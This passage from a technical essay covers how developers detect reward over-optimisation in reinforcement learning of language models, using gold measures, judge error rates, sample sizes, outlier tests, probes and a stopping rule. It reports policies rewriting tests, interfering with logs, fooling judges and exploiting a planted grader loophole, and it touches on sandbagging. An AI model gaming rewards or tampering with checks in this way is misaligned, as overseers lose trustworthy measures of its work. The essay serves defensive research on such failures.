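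The gold measure also has to be one the policy can't tamper with. In the Fudan survey, Wang and colleagues describe policies that raise their scores by changing the environment, for example by rewriting tests or interfering with logs. If the gold measure runs in the same environment, the policy could corrupt it along with the proxy, and both curves would rise.

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can shrink even as the judge gets worse, because its errors can cancel out. The judge in the first section's invented example accepted 54 of 60 right answers and 12 of 40 wrong ones, so its acceptance rate was 6 points above the policy's accuracy. Suppose it later accepts 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Acceptance and accuracy are now both 60%, but the judge's MCC has dropped from 0.62 to 0.17.

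A judge's scores can correlate with correctness without being useful for training. A judge might give high scores to every answer on easy problems and low scores to every answer on hard ones. Its scores would then correlate with correctness across the whole set, but GRPO compares only answers to the same problem, and the scores don't distinguish between those. A developer with several answers per problem can correct for this by subtracting each problem's average from both the judge's scores and the correctness scores before computing the correlation.

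MCC also depends on the policy's accuracy, as the first section showed. Wang's fooled fraction avoids this by counting only wrong answers.

The rate of agreement between judge and gold measure is less useful than any of these, because it counts accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one equally. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, gave a 7-billion-parameter judge either generic grading instructions or instructions tuned on labelled examples, without any reinforcement learning. On customer-service tasks, the judge agreed with the true outcomes about equally often under both sets (p = 0.248), but it passed 17.3% of failed attempts with the generic instructions and 11.5% with the tuned ones. Quinn and colleagues argue that this rate matters more than agreement, since a false pass can put a broken agent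 into use, while a false fail only leads to a retry.

They are right about the costs, but their own result is weak. The two rates fit 9 and 6 out of 52 failures, so the whole improvement comes from three attempts and could easily be chance. Those same three attempts were too few to make the difference in agreement significant.

### How many labels does it take?

If a policy solves 61% of the problems, 200 labels give a standard error of

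√(0.61 × 0.39 / 200) = 0.035

or about 3.5 points. Suppose a developer draws new problems at each checkpoint and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 61% to 56%, using a test at the 5% level. The number of labels needed at each checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.61 × 0.39 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 0.05² ≈ 1,520

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 10-point fall takes only about a quarter as many labels.

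Testing the same problems every time reduces the number, because differences in difficulty between the two sets no longer add noise. Only the problems whose result changes then matter. McNemar's test compares how many went from right to wrong with how many went the other way. If D is the share of problems whose result changes in either direction, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − 0.05²) / 0.05²

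| Results that change (D) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Labels per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 |
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 460 |
| 25% | 15% | 10% | 780 |
| 49% | 27% | 22% | 1,520 |

The last row is what we'd expect if the answers at the two checkpoints were unrelated. In that case, using the same problems at both doesn't help. Random sampling moves D toward that row's value even if the policy hasn't changed. If the policy solves a problem 60% of the time, two tries will give different results 48% of the time. Greedy answers avoid this noise, and averaging several sampled answers reduces it.

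Several answers to one problem give less information about accuracy on that type of problem than the same number of answers to different problems. For example, if a model answers each of 50 problems four times, and results on the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers estimate accuracy only as precisely as 200/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent answers would.

Measuring the judge's false positive rate also takes more labels than measuring accuracy, because only wrong answers count towards it. At 61% accuracy, 200 answers include 78 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of those, the standard error of its false positive rate is 5.2 points.

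Finally, repeated testing produces false alarms. If a developer compares 20 checkpoints with the starting model at the 5% level, a healthy run will produce one false alarm on average. A stricter level of 0.25% per comparison makes false alarms rare but nearly doubles the labels needed, from 460 to about 880 in the table's second row. Checking whether a fall persists at the next checkpoint requires fewer labels but delays the alarm.

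### A collapse at a small KL distance

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) logged a proxy and a gold measure side by side. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The run was almost bound to fail, because the reward depended on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, but not on whether the answer was right. They tested three checkpoints from early in the 476-step run on 84 held-out questions.

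| Step | KL distance | Proxy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

Accuracy fell by 17 points while the KL distance stayed below 0.01, so a small KL distance does not prove safety. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(K/2). For whole answers, that limit is 2 points at step 15 and 6 points at step 45. The true accuracies of the policies at those two steps could then differ by no more than about 8 points, which makes the 17-point fall puzzling.

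The log probably averages the KL over tokens, as some GRPO software does. Answers averaged 136 tokens early in the run, so 0.0073 per token would be about 1 nat per answer. In Gans's three-answer example, quality peaks at 0.61 nats. Developers should therefore check whether a logged KL value is per token or per answer before treating it as small.

Chance may also have contributed. Correct answers fell from 42 (50%) to 28 (33%), a difference of about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two samples as independent. There was only one training run.

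In the full run, accuracy clearly fell, from 50.0% to 7.2% on a separate set of 320 questions. Of these, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right.

However, this collapse is weak evidence about the model's legal reasoning. The model was supposed to give its answer on the last line, and the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, but Sahoo and Shenk limited responses to 256 tokens, which is too short for that many words. By the second half of training, the average response was 250 tokens long. The policy may have learned not to commit to an answer, as the paper's subtitle suggests, or the limit may have cut off its answers. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, but running the trained model with a higher limit would do it.

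When the trained model answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, and in the 84-question set only one of five answers was right. A developer should therefore track the share of complete answers separately from their accuracy. The gold measure was also poorly suited to detecting a loss of reasoning, because guessing gives 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions. A model that started at 55.6% and then only guessed would have lost less than 6 points.

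### Measures of divergence

Sahoo and Shenk propose two summary measures. The first, the Goodhart Divergence Metric, is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of 128 answers. They expect it to be near 1 when the reward is working as intended and near or below 0 when the policy is exploiting it. The metric ended at −0.020.

But the correlation had been close to zero for most of the run, because this proxy had little to do with correctness from the start. The metric therefore showed that the reward was bad but not when the policy began to exploit it. When scores are unrelated, a correlation over 128 answers has a standard error of about 0.09, so small dips below zero are indistinguishable from noise. Even a fairly good judge can fall well short of 1, and the one in the first section's example has a correlation of 0.62 with the truth.

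The second measure, the Regret Gap, is the gain in the proxy that a gain in true reward doesn't explain:

RG = (change in proxy) − α × (change in true reward)

The constant α converts true reward into proxy units. It is the slope of a line fitted to predict the proxy from the true reward over the first 10% of training, when the two are assumed to rise together. The Regret Gap ended at 1.097.

That assumption looks wrong in this run, because the first 10% of training ends at about step 48 and so includes the whole fall in accuracy from 50% to 33%. If the proxy rises while the true reward falls during the fitting period, α is negative, and later falls in true reward make the Regret Gap smaller. For example, if the proxy later rises by 1.5 and the true reward falls by 0.5, the gap is 2.0 with α = 1 but 1.0 with α = −1. Setting α using answers from the starting model would be safer.

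Both measures also have a problem that comes from the definition of true reward, which is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 questions, the average true reward was 0.500 − 0.400 = 0.10 before training and about 0.072 − 0.037 = 0.03 afterwards. It changed little even though accuracy fell by 43 points, because a model that guesses and a model that gives no answer both score close to zero.

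### When there are no trusted labels

When there is no gold measure, the closest substitute is a second judge or probe that is not used in training. A growing share of answers that the training judge accepts but the held-out judge rejects is a warning sign.

The warning is weaker when the judges share more errors. In the first section's example, the wrong answers that the training judge accepts rise from 12 to 32 in every 100 answers. Suppose the held-out judge rejects 10% of the right answers that the training judge accepts. If it also rejects 70% of the wrong ones, the disagreements rise from 14 to 28 in every 100 answers. If it rejects only 20% of the wrong ones, because the two judges have similar weaknesses, the disagreements rise from 8 to 12. Unlabelled answers are easy to collect, so the developer could measure even that small rise precisely. But the developer can't find the wrong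 answers that both judges accept by collecting more answers. Zhou's results showed that the overlap in errors varies a great deal between judges.

A held-out probe's scores can also drift as ordinary training changes the policy's activations. Running the policy's text through the original model removes that drift, but it discards any evidence that exists only in the policy's activations. A held-out scorer also loses some of its independence whenever the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint or change the reward.

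A change in the distribution of scores can be another clue. If most scores were spread between 0.3 and 0.9 and now cluster just on the favourable side of the threshold, the policy may be optimising for the threshold. But scores also get better when a policy has really improved, and Cundy and Gleave found shifted probe scores in a policy that was mostly truthful.

Surface features are easy to count. In the legal run, citations per response rose from 0.06 to 0.61, legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08, and average length from 107 to 193 words. In the Countdown runs, stock phrases spread to every response. Counting such features detects over-optimisation only if the developer has guessed which ones the policy will exploit. A check for growing length would have missed the exploits in Wang's runs, where the accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones.

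A count can also fail because it measures the same thing as the reward. Sahoo and Shenk built a Confidence Theater Score from the same three features as their proxy, to measure how lawyerly a response looked. The score depended almost entirely on length. It rose early in the run as accuracy fell, but by the end nearly every response scored close to 1, so it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that a diagnostic must not share its structure with the proxy. They also checked whether citations had a plausible form, and all 12 case names extracted from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions passed. But the check only required each party's name to have at least three letters, and it couldn't establish whether a case exists, which requires a legal database.

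### Outliers inside a reward model

Another approach is to look for outliers in the reward model's internal representations of answers. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to compress each answer into a vector before scoring it. The training objective penalises any information in the vector that doesn't help predict which answer people prefer. When they optimised a policy, the vectors for many of its answers were far from those for the starting model's answers. GPT-4 usually judged these outliers to be over-optimised.

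To track this during training, they grouped the policy's answers into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model. Their Cluster Separation Index is the sum of these distances, weighted by cluster size. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They noted that the method reacts with some delay, and they had tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

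A follow-up from largely the same group, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a statistical test. Write **s** for an answer's vector, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (**s** − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**s** − μ)

Mahalanobis distance (D) measures how far a vector is from the average starting vector, relative to the normal spread in each direction. Suppose the starting vectors have two independent dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 from the average along the first gives D² = 0.25, and the same shift along the second gives D² = 25. If the starting vectors are normally distributed, only 1% of them have a D² above 9.21, so only the second shift is an outlier. The indicator of over-optimisation is the share of the policy's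 answers with a D² above 9.21.

The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, the share typically stayed low at first and then rose sharply as training continued. Plain Euclidean distance was much worse at separating the over-optimised answers.

This evidence is broader than in 2024, but it has the same weakness. Nobody checked the outliers against a gold measure. GPT-4 labelled them using a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution, straying from the request, and repetition. The indicator therefore detects answers that show familiar symptoms. A fluent answer with one wrong step, like those that fooled Wang's judges, might not be an outlier. The indicator could also flag good answers, because a policy that has become much better than the starting model will produce unusual answers too.

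The method also depends on InfoRM's compressed space. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to over-optimised answers, so a developer can't simply apply the test to an existing one. The developer could use InfoRM only as a monitor and take the reward from a different model. If InfoRM also supplies the reward, its errors affect both the training and the test.

The 2025 work also subtracts the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. Policies trained this way had few outliers, but the penalty directly encourages that, so a low share of outliers is no longer independent evidence that the policies are not over-optimised. Miao and colleagues also report better results in GPT-4's comparisons of answers, which is more convincing because the penalty doesn't use GPT-4.

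The 1% cut-off shouldn't be taken literally either. The most extreme starting vectors were discarded to make the rest look more normal. This shrinks the spread, so ordinary answers can count as outliers. A developer should measure the false-alarm rate on fresh answers from the starting model.

### Does a probe add anything to reading the output?

Probes might detect exploitation that isn't visible in the text, but in the small planted-loophole experiment from the previous section they had no such advantage. The policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as 25 − 12 − 18. The automatic grader accepted both the right answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus.

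At first the policy did not find the loophole. The experimenter then included the wrong total in the prompt as a previous attempt, added an example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. Within about five training steps, accuracy fell from 64% to zero and every answer exploited the loophole. A developer who tested a checkpoint every 50 steps would have missed the whole transition.

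The experimenter labelled answers from the trained model and fitted a probe to its activations. The AUROC of each detector was:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on average activation over the answer | 0.998 |
| Size of the number in the answer | 0.98 |
| Model's own probability for its answer | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.565 |

Checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt detected every case. The probe did little better than guessing before the policy began to write, so it gave no early warning. Fitting the probe also required labelled examples of the exploit, which a developer wouldn't have until the exploitation had started.

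In a second version, the grader required at least four lines of working. The policy learned to do the arithmetic, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. It almost never used the obvious exploit of writing plausible steps and then giving the planted number, which would have been a fairer test for a probe. The experiment used one small model and single runs, so it doesn't show that disguised exploits are rare in general.

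*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested the same concern more directly, on sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions or reasoning, reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. So a probe that scores well on ordinary test data may mostly be detecting what an attentive reader could have seen. Before relying on a probe, a developer should compare it with a text-only classifier on the same answers. The probe is more useful if it catches cases that the classifier misses, but it may be worth using anyway because it takes little compute.

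### A rule for stopping early

A developer with trusted labels can stop training when gold accuracy has clearly fallen and return to an earlier checkpoint. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for stopping before the fall. To use it, the developer doesn't have to measure true reward during training, but does need a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

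The theory describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies define a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies form a shape with flat sides. A reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a side of the shape, and then along that side. The true reward usually rises until the policy first reaches a side, and it may fall after this or a later change of direction.

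Suppose the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's, and the policy is moving at an angle φ from the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the angle between the movement and the true reward is φ + θ. The true reward is certain to keep rising only if that sum is below 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Since cos φ is the rate at which the proxy rises, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate, the rule is to stop when

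(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (fastest possible gain per unit of distance)

Training should stop once the proxy's rate of increase falls below half its maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or below 87% of its maximum if θ is 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule often stopped training while the true reward was still rising, and on average this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. That loss may be acceptable when a fall would be very harmful.

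The guarantee holds only if the real angle is within the limit set for θ. If the angle is larger, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert evaluations or from the amount of data used to learn the reward, so using the rule still requires some trusted information.

The angle between the proxy and the true reward can be large even when the two correlate well on the base model's answers. In Gans's three-answer example, that correlation is 0.88, but the base model almost never gives answer C, and the angle counts all three answers equally. With each reward's average subtracted, the true qualities are (0.267, −0.033, −0.233) and the proxy scores are (0.04, −0.10, 0.06). Their dot product is zero, so the angle is 90 degrees and the rule allows no useful training. Yet optimisation with a KL penalty, which takes into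 account how rare C is, raised quality from 0.743 to 0.862.

Applying the rule to a language model would be even harder. Each situation is a different piece of text and each action a possible next token, so the developer would have to estimate distances in a very large space from a limited number of samples. A useful first test would be a task with an exact checker, such as Countdown, where researchers could measure the true reward. They could then see whether an approximate version of the rule stops training before accuracy falls, and how much improvement is lost by stopping early.
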